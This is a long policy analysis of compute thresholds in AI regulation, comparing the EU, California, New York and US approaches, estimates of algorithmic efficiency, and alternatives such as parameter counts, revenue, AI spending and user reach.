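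Epoch attributes the change to better post-training, the further training that follows the initial bulk phase. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for the bulk phase as for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. Epoch's rough estimate is that a developer using them can reach the same performance with a tenth of the compute in the bulk phase. OpenAI applied them to a smaller model because applying them at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time and experiments than it could manage under competitive pressure. Some of GPT-5's advantage also came from extra inference compute.

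GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and used around a fifth of its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter by Anson Ho. Yet GPT-5 scored slightly higher on the capability scale, at 2.65 against 2.51. A fifth of Grok 4's compute is about 10²⁶ FLOP. On these estimates, GPT-5, then one of the most capable models in the world, was almost exactly at California's threshold, so a small error in the estimates would decide its tier.

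Such cases weaken a simple argument for thresholds. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that the leading language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". That was a fair description of earlier GPT models. But Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals.

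This may have been temporary. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, because post-training compute was growing too fast to remain a small part of the total. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which led Epoch's capability index in September 2026, according to Epoch's *AI software progress*. But Epoch still lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the prediction came true.

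### How a fixed threshold ages

If better methods and data cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of r each year, then after t years the requirement is

C(t) = C(0) / rᵗ

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r = 3 each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 takes 10²⁵ / 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, in 2026. A model with that ability would have been at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, but a model trained in 2026 could match it with one twenty-seventh of that compute.

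The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the study's result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also relies on a 2024 study and gives a range of 2 to 6.

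Later estimates of algorithmic progress are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues get sixfold a year from their capability scale, but their results range from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama models they use. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, gets 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It draws a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far.

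The models that reach an ability with the least compute matter more to a regulator than average ones, because they are the first to do so below a compute threshold. In Mertens and colleagues' data, average efficiency improved 7.5-fold between the first and last periods of the study, or a little over threefold a year. Over the whole study, the least compute with which any major developer reached a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell much more, by 50-fold. When smaller developers are included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

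Ho reviews these estimates in his newsletter. His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Unlike the 2024 study's estimate, his includes gains from post-training. It is probably the best current estimate, but it is a judgment based on poor data, and Ho says it might change from one day to the next.

*Compute needed in 2026 for an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023*

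| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Needed in 2026 (FLOP) | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Ho's 80% range | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 2024 study, initial training only | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.1 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10²² | 1.3 years |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 10²² | 1 year |
| 50× | High end of Ho's 80% range | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 7 months |

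The EU's threshold (10²⁵ FLOP) is a tenth of California's (10²⁶), so the last column also shows how long it takes before an ability that first needed 10²⁶ FLOP can be reached with 10²⁵. Ho's best guess is a year.

The rate in the bottom row is hard to believe. It would mean that someone could now match a leading model of 2023 with about a thousandth of the compute used to train the 3.8-billion-parameter model that the European Commission gives as an example. A rate that fast may hold for a few months, or on one benchmark, without holding for three years.

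A single rate of efficiency gain may also not apply at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The researchers estimate that others from the literature add less than another tenfold, and much of the remaining gain depends on scale.

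Ho's newsletter gives an example from the same work, comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If other innovations work the same way, each one will save less as developers apply it to smaller runs, and a fixed threshold will become outdated more slowly than the formula suggests. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³, so this is far from certain at the compute levels that laws use as thresholds.

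Better data is the other likely explanation for the fast rates. Developers now filter their training text heavily and add synthetic examples of the tasks they want a model to do. Ho suspects that this accounts for much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Better data may also make progress look faster than it is, if models have improved most on the tasks that benchmarks measure.

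Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the compute threshold goes out of date more slowly, at least for some abilities. If the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score fell threefold a year, then by Mertens and colleagues' slope, a model with fixed compute should gain about nine percentage points a year from a starting score of 50%. A rise that fast would be easy to notice, but the MMLU-Pro ceiling stayed fairly stable. The results may differ because the two groups studied different models or measured progress differently. The threshold seems to go out of date at different speeds for different abilities, and nobody has measured the speed for the dangerous ones.

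*The Closing Window* (2026) describes what happens if efficiency keeps improving and governments keep lowering their thresholds to match. Eventually a developer could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor, and even perfectly set thresholds would stop working.

### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch's list of the largest models has 33 with at least 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Only two of them, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶), are above 10²⁶, and Epoch considers anything from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ likely for Claude Opus 4. Including Grok 4 brings the number above 10²⁶ to three. The newest models on the list are from mid-2025, so the true totals are almost certainly higher now.

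The mid-2025 count of 33 is itself approximate. Epoch rates nine of its estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative, and it gives no figure for eight of the speculative ones. It names another 22 models that are probably below 10²⁵ but can't rule them out. Six of the 33 are within 20% of the threshold, so a modest error would move them below it.

Counts also differ because people count different things. Epoch, for instance, treats Llama 3.1 405B and all its variants as one model. Counting each variant separately would give a larger total from the same training run.

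When a developer hasn't released enough detail to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch often estimates it from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the compute and scores of models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to infer another model's compute from its score. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimates are useful for making a list, but they aren't evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores, because Epoch assumed that it does in order to produce them.

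Inflection AI's Inflection-2.5 shows how adjusting a compute estimate for capability can affect a model's tier. The company reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch's estimate of GPT-4, just under the EU's threshold. Epoch raised the figure to 10²⁵ FLOP, which put the model on its list, because the model outperformed an earlier Inflection model that had used that much.

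Outside estimates of training compute are unlikely to get much better, because developers increasingly keep data set sizes and parameter counts secret (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*). The number of models above the compute thresholds will still rise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

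### Whether compute is a good first filter

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* is the fullest defence of using compute this way. They argue that compute is the best first filter available because it is easy to calculate, it is known early and outsiders can check it. They add that a compute threshold is hard to evade, since a developer who cuts compute to stay under it will usually get a less capable model.

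Sara Hooker makes the main case against relying on training compute in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), written when she led the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models. She calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and argues that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. She concludes that compute thresholds, as governments had set them, were shortsighted and likely to fail.

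Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises real problems but lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They would use a threshold only to trigger closer scrutiny, not to determine which safeguards a developer must keep. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how much should depend on a threshold.

Developers can calculate their own training compute to within the tolerances that regulators allow. They also know the figure early, which is the strongest part of the case for basing risk tiers on compute. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but Zhang and colleagues' curves suggest that planned compute gives a reasonable idea of how good the finished model could be, at least on some kinds of task.

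Outside checks on training compute are weaker in practice than in theory. The two published figures for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of about 60, and one is above California's threshold and the other below it. Heim and Koessler had in mind checks by data centre owners, who can see how much computing a customer uses, rather than by researchers working from public information. But some developers, such as Google, train models in their own data centres, so a regulator would have no independent owner to ask and would need access to the company's records or the power to inspect its hardware.

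The argument about evasion holds for a given method of training, as Heim and Koessler say. They expect efficiency to improve gradually across the industry, not to give one company a quick way around the rules. GPT-5 suggests that efficiency can sometimes improve quickly. Within about six months, OpenAI released a much better model that took less compute to train, and it did so for commercial reasons, without needing to avoid a threshold. This doesn't show that a company could do the same whenever it liked, but the 41-fold spread in efficiency suggests that some companies have a fair amount of room below a threshold.

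Heim and Koessler also recommended counting only the compute used in the initial bulk phase of training, partly because later training usually added only about 1% more. That was reasonable in 2024 but is much harder to defend now that post-training is responsible for a large share of what new models can do.

Hooker's claim that the relationship is changing quickly has held up well. Even Ho's low estimate, a halving each year, means that a threshold covers noticeably less three years after a legislature chose it. Her claim about uncertainty is right for individual models, because compute leaves much of the variation in their scores unexplained. It is too strong for the best attainable scores on broad knowledge, which followed compute fairly closely in Zhang and colleagues' data. Zhang and colleagues also tested her later argument that bigger models no longer reliably do better on open benchmarks,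 and found that it depends on the task. Small models have nearly caught up in mathematics but not on MMLU-Pro.

One of Hooker's objections is out of date. In 2024 she pointed out that no model in use met the US executive order's criteria, and took this as a sign that regulators were preparing for imagined future models while neglecting existing ones. Grok-3, released in February 2025, passed the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations about a year and a half after it was set. President Trump had revoked the order in January 2025.

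Both sides would update thresholds over time and combine them with other measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a guide for policymakers based on Hooker's essay, suggests replacing fixed thresholds with dynamic ones. In principle, this keeps thresholds from going out of date, but someone still has to choose how fast they change. A threshold set at 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and lowered to track a fixed level of ability would now be 1.3 × 10²⁴ at the low end of Ho's range and 8 × 10¹⁹ at the high end. The lower threshold would cover an enormous number of harmless models.

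Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which multiplies a model's training compute by the efficiency of the methods used to build it. It should track capability better than raw compute does. But researchers usually infer efficiency from the finished model's capability, so a regulator couldn't know effective compute with any confidence before training, when a compute measure is most useful.

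A regulator could avoid choosing a rate by testing a sample of the best models just below the threshold each year and lowering the threshold whenever one proved dangerous. The tests would also give some idea of how many dangerous models fall below the threshold. Experts would have to test models that currently escape testing, though the sample could be small.

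## Sources of capability that the compute count leaves out

Even an accurate count of a model's training operations can be a poor guide to its abilities, because some abilities come from operations outside the count and others from a small number of operations within it. This hardly mattered when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pre-training, the initial bulk phase, then took 90–99% of training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and inference compute. CERRE (2025), a European think tank, warns that distillation and small specialised models may quickly make training compute a poor proxy for risk.

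### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Ordinary training uses only the token that came next in a text. Distillation also uses the probability that the teacher gave to each possible next token, so the student learns more from every token. Developers use compute to train the teacher, to produce those probabilities with it, and to train the student.

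The gain from distillation can be large. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a model distilled from Google's language model BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. But both models are tiny by current standards, and the gain is harder to isolate for newer models, such as the smaller Llama 4 models that Meta distilled from Behemoth.

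The European Commission's list of exclusions covers the teacher model's training but not the operations used to run the teacher, so its general rule seems to count those operations. Erben and colleagues also recommend counting the operations used to run the teacher but not those used to train it.

New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). A distilled model could therefore be in the upper tier because of the model it was distilled from, whatever its own operation count. The amended law dropped this provision, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

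### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material, such as text, that a model generates. The new model trains only on the finished text, unlike in distillation from probabilities. Developers also use models to filter and rewrite human text. Kimi K2's Chinese developers used models to generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

Generating a token requires only a forward pass, which takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training on that token. If the model generating the data is three times as large as the model being trained, generation and training take the same amount of compute per token. Epoch AI estimates that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of its pre-training compute budget, and calls that a relatively extreme case.

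A small model trained on synthetic data reached 68% on a mathematics benchmark after a little further training. Erben and colleagues report that a model with only 125 million parameters reached 63% in the same research. Earlier models had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on that benchmark. These results cover one set of school-level problems, though, and small models still seem less flexible than larger ones across subjects.

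The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data only if the data is private, reasoning that nobody may be able to tell public synthetic data from other public data, so two models with the same design and training data can have different official compute totals. The 2023 US executive order did not count compute used to generate synthetic data at all.

### A small model with a large teacher

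Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B generated all of that text. The student is invented, but the teacher's size and training compute are Meta's real figures. The student's own training takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The teacher's forward passes, at about 2 operations per parameter for each token, take

2 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

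Training the teacher had already taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

*Three totals for the same invented student*

| Operations included | Total (FLOP) | EU threshold of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Student's training and the teacher's generation of text | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| Both of those and the teacher's training | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | Above |

Under the Commission's guidelines, the first total applies if the generated text is public and the second if it is private. The student has the same parameters and abilities either way. The 30% error the Commission tolerates can't account for the difference, since adding 30% to the first total gives only 8.2 × 10²⁴.

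Few developers would generate that much text. But the student passes the threshold once the teacher has generated about 4.6 trillion tokens, including any that are discarded. If the developer keeps half of the tokens, the student passes the threshold with 2.3 trillion usable ones.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and a program or another model scores the attempts. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This is how developers turn a model that predicts text into one that reasons through problems.

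In reinforcement learning, generating attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it. A count of only the parameter updates would have missed 99.8% of that compute.

Current rules count most of this compute. The Commission's general rule covers both the attempts and the updates. It excludes the training of separate models that score the attempts, although those models affect how much the main model learns. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers credited such models, and a "universal verifier", for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

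The larger problem is that a compute total counts every operation equally. Epoch compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Epoch thinks the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. By comparison, the average relation that Mertens and colleagues found between compute and MMLU-Pro scores implies that 10% more compute would raise a score of 48% to about 49%.

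Part of o1's gain came from reasoning at greater length when it answered, and OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures. R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, provides better evidence because the same model can be compared before and after reinforcement learning. That training raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71% and took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Mathematics answers are easy to check automatically, so the gain may well be smaller in fields where answers are harder to check.

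Adding 10% or 20% to a model's training compute changes its tier only if the model was already close to the threshold. Reinforcement learning may come to add a larger share than that. In 2025 Epoch found that the compute developers used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and thought it could soon exceed pre-training compute. Compute totals would then reflect more of the contribution from reinforcement learning, but they still wouldn't show which operations were productive.

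### Inference compute

A model can use more compute on a question by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or by producing many answers and choosing among them. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) adds a second term to the usual compute for a forward pass, and this term grows with the length of the text the model has to take into account. Long reasoning therefore uses more compute per token than short answers.

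For a model with 100 billion parameters, a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP, counting only 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A hundred attempts of 50,000 tokens each take about 10¹⁸, ten thousand times as much. Both figures are negligible next to a training run, but the difference in results can be large. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's score rose from 71% to 86.7% when the company scored the most common of 64 answers to each question instead of single answers. The model's parameters and training compute were the same in both tests.

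AlphaGo Zero shows a larger effect in a narrower setting. On the Elo scale used for chess and Go, DeepMind rated it 5,185 when it searched ahead before each move and 3,055 when the same network chose moves without searching. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a more gradual pattern in language models, in which accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of inference compute. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds a similar number of percentage points until the score nears its ceiling.

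No current threshold counts the inference compute that a model uses to answer users. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might require only 10²⁴ in one that samples and reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, but sampling and reasoning at length do reduce the training compute needed for a given ability. Tools such as web search and coding environments also improve results without extra training.

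Erben and colleagues would leave inference compute out of thresholds aimed at developers, because they expect downstream users to apply inference-time techniques. That reason is less persuasive now that developers sell reasoning models with several effort settings. They would still count inference compute when it is part of training, as it was for AlphaGo Zero.

### Biological models

Some AI models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use these models to predict what a mutation does or to design new proteins. The models have a small vocabulary and a narrow subject, so developers can build useful ones with far less compute than a leading chatbot needs.

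This is probably why the 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold for biological models, though its text doesn't explain the number. The general threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed every biological model then known, while the separate threshold of 10²³ was close to the compute used to train the largest of them. By the usual formula, training xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters that Chinese researchers presented in 2023, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

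Later models went further past it. EvolutionaryScale, a US company, reported 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its 2024 protein model ESM3. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is still less than a quarter of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about a forty-fifth of California's threshold.

Legal definitions can also exclude these models, whatever their compute. The Commission's test for a general-purpose model requires the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, so a model that outputs only DNA sequences fails it. California's definition likewise covers only general models trained on broad data. Since President Trump revoked the executive order, none of the laws compared earlier has had a separate compute threshold for biological models.

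The evidence on hazards is mixed. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. The predecessor was trained with a little over 10²² FLOP, about a tenth of the executive order's threshold. These viruses can't infect people, and the work needed specialists and a well-equipped laboratory, so the result is some distance from a weapon. But it shows that a model trained with well under 10²³ FLOP can help experts design a working virus.

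RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They placed 13 in the group that most needed action, and most of those were fully open to the public. A tool's danger depends heavily on its purpose and training data. Evo 2's developers, for instance, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Including them would have made the model more hazardous while barely changing its training compute.

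### Redefining compute to include more

Regulators could widen the definition of training compute. The Commission has already done this for private synthetic data, and it says its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. But each addition makes the total harder to measure, and some would make it a worse guide to capability.

Counting generated data is feasible when one company runs both models and keeps records of what it discarded. If the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer may not know how many parameters the teacher has, and can't apply the formula without that number. An auditor would struggle too, because, as Erben and colleagues point out, it is difficult to tell whether a data set contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it.

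Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would capture too many models. Every student that learned from Llama 3.1 405B would have 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP added to its total. A student with a billion parameters and a trillion training tokens takes only 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, but it would enter the EU's upper tier along with models thousands of times its size. A regulator could assign each student a share of the teacher's compute, but nobody can reliably calculate that share. New York's original provision avoided the calculation because it applied based only on whether a model came from a frontier model. However, it defined distillation as producing a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so someone would have had to test the model's capabilities.

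The most direct fix would be to give more weight to productive operations, such as those in reinforcement learning, but Epoch AI concludes that researchers don't yet understand how much each use of compute contributes to capability or how the uses interact. For example, the value of reasoning training may depend on the quality of the model it starts from.

Inference compute is the hardest of these sources to include in a compute count, because it depends on how people use a model. If a regulator added up the operations used to answer users, a popular but mediocre model could have a higher total than a much more capable one with few customers. The total would also keep rising after release. A regulator could instead measure what a model can do with a fixed amount of inference compute, but that would be a capability test rather than a compute count.

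Estimates of training compute are less exact than the thresholds imply. Erben and colleagues compared two standard methods, one based on hardware use and the other on the model's design, and found that their estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. To keep reporting manageable, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. By Epoch's estimate, o1's reasoning training would have fallen under that 20% limit.

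A wider definition would also rely more heavily on developers' own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical means of checking reported compute. Even a data centre owner who can check a customer's training run can't see how much compute another company used on a teacher model a year earlier. Heim and Koessler valued compute because it can be known early and checked by outsiders, and both advantages therefore shrink as the definition widens. Counting the compute behind generated data seems worthwhile where the developer ran the teacher model itself. For the other sources, testing the finished model would probably reveal more than counting more operations.

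## Parameter count, company revenue and number of users

Rule-makers who don't want to rely only on compute can use three other numbers that are easy to obtain. A developer knows its model's parameter count before training starts, totals its revenue once a year, and can count its users after release. Laws already refer to all three, usually alongside compute.

### Parameter count

Three of the provisions described earlier use parameter count, but none of them sets a model's tier by that count alone. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) includes "at least tens of billions" of parameters in its definition of a dual-use model. Recital 98 of the EU AI Act treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality, and Annex XIII lists parameter count first among its criteria for designation.

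The European Commission converted the recital's billion parameters into a compute threshold of 10²³ FLOP because compute combines model size and data in one number, which let it use a single threshold. The change matters for two of its own examples, since a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the compute threshold and one with 600 million parameters exceeds it.

The conversion also depends on which models the Commission treats as typical. It raised the threshold after its public consultation because several of its original examples were research models that academic groups and nonprofits had trained with less compute. A model with one billion parameters needs about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10²³ FLOP, more than DeepSeek used for a model with 671 billion parameters.

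### Mixture-of-experts models

That DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V3, shows another problem with parameter counts, which is that a model may use only a fraction of its parameters on each token. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter helps to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many blocks, called experts, and a trained router sends each token to only a few of them. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), DeepSeek-V3's router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, while other experts process every token. Only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, about one in 18, are active at a time.

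DeepSeek (2024) trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the usual formula gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The lower figure is correct because experts that don't receive a token do no calculations on it.

*Two open models from 2024*

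| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek-V3 has about two-thirds more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, but less than a tenth of the active parameters and compute. DeepSeek reported that its model outperformed all other open models of the time, including Llama. In this case, total parameter count correctly ranked the two models by performance, but compute did not.

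A law that uses parameter counts has to specify whether it means total or active parameters. The US order applied to a model that "contains" tens of billions of parameters, which suggests the total. Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B has 46.7 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones, so it would clearly meet the size condition if the law counts total parameters, but probably not if it counts only active ones.

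### Small models that beat larger ones

Parameter count has become a less reliable guide to ability, more because of better training than because of mixture-of-experts designs. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. OpenAI hasn't published either model's size.

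The gains have continued since then. The best 13-billion-parameter models in Zhang and colleagues' data can now score about 94% on hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024 that was almost certainly much larger, scored 50% on similar problems.

Size still matters for broad knowledge. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 13-billion-parameter model can score at most 52% on MMLU-Pro, while DeepSeek-V3 had already scored 75.9% in 2024, though the test conditions may have differed. A parameter threshold, like a compute threshold, would therefore probably work better for dangers that depend on broad knowledge than for those that depend on reasoning.

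If a regulator already knows a model's training compute, the active parameter count mostly shows how the developer divided that compute between model size and data. The total count adds information because it determines how much memory the model needs to run. Small models can be riskier because they need less. Someone can run a downloaded model with 13 billion parameters on a good home computer, where the developer can't see how it is used, while one with 671 billion needs a specialised server.

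### California's revenue test

California uses revenue to decide which frontier developers must meet its full set of requirements. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for state legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer with $500 million or less in revenue must publish information about a new model, including its release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. None of the required information concerns dangerous capabilities. A developer above the threshold must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

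The test is meant to avoid placing too heavy a burden on startups, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The threshold was $100 million at the time of that analysis, and legislators later raised it to $500 million as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents.

A compute threshold already excludes most small companies, however. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the cost of the largest training runs in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold automatically exempts smaller developers. DeepSeek put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. At the same cost per operation, reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $170 million, not including salaries or earlier experiments.

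Revenue therefore adds little to what compute already indicates about a developer's resources. The exception is a company that can pay for an enormous training run but doesn't yet sell much, such as a new laboratory with rich investors. It could release a model as capable as any competitor's and publish only the short report, although it would still have to tell the state about critical safety incidents.

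Fast-growing companies also get a delay, because the law's revenue threshold applies to the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and earns $5 billion in 2027 has only the lighter duties until 2028.

California applies its full duties only to developers that pass both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so the revenue condition can only shrink the group that the compute threshold selects. A capable model from a small firm can fall below the compute threshold anyway. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of that compute, so the model would not bring its developer under the full duties, whatever the developer's revenue.

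Revenue is better evidence of what a company can afford than of what its model can do. It is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding who should pay for expensive paperwork, but a poor one for deciding whose models need testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepts the use of revenue to shield startups.

### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make a property of the company the main trigger for regulation. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure only as an illustration. Because the test uses spending instead of revenue, it would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no products to sell.

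One argument against relying on training compute is that it is becoming hard to define. If a training run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy, the law has to specify whether the repeated computation counts. If a model keeps learning after release, its training may never end. US states could answer such questions differently, so the same model might be in the upper tier in one state and not in another.

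They also argue that some risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one, even if each is far below a compute threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main comparison is between banks and medicines. US regulators approve drugs individually, because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They regulate many financial institutions as companies, because financial products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. A regulator that oversees the company also doesn't have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

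A spending test has a practical advantage for a model like GPT-5, whose estimated training compute is almost exactly at California's threshold. OpenAI would have the same duties whichever side of the threshold the model fell on.

A company might try to avoid such a test by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. Another objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the leading ones. They admit they have no very good solution for those models, but argue that the leading companies would still need their own oversight.

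*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" for a similar reason. Small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, and the report gives DeepSeek as an example. Even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by number of employees. A test of company size could also cover huge firms in other industries that are only trying AI out.

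A test based on AI spending solves the last problem, because a supermarket chain's other costs don't count. But it may still miss DeepSeek. The proposed threshold is about 180 times the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3, although that figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so the company certainly spent more in total. Lowering the threshold enough to be sure of catching such companies would bring in many others.

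Research spending adds information beyond one model's training compute because it includes work on data, experiments and training methods, which can make a model much better without adding much to that compute. But it still measures resources, so it fails in the same way as compute when a developer achieves a lot with little money.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a compromise in which one model above 10²⁶ FLOP would trigger duties for the whole company. SB 53 is close to this because it also requires large frontier developers to explain their security, internal governance and internal use of models.

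The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, created a category of "covered frontier models" for voluntary oversight. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the executive branch is also considering an industry self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Applying those rules would require a definition of "frontier developer."

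### Counting users

The number of users measures a model's place in society rather than the resources behind it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote, because otherwise nearly every internet user would count toward the reach of every major model.

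They propose that companies offering access to a model report three figures each month:

- registered users who sent it more than a set number of requests through a website or app
- unregistered users who did the same, counted by internet address
- customers who sent it more than a set number of requests through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model.

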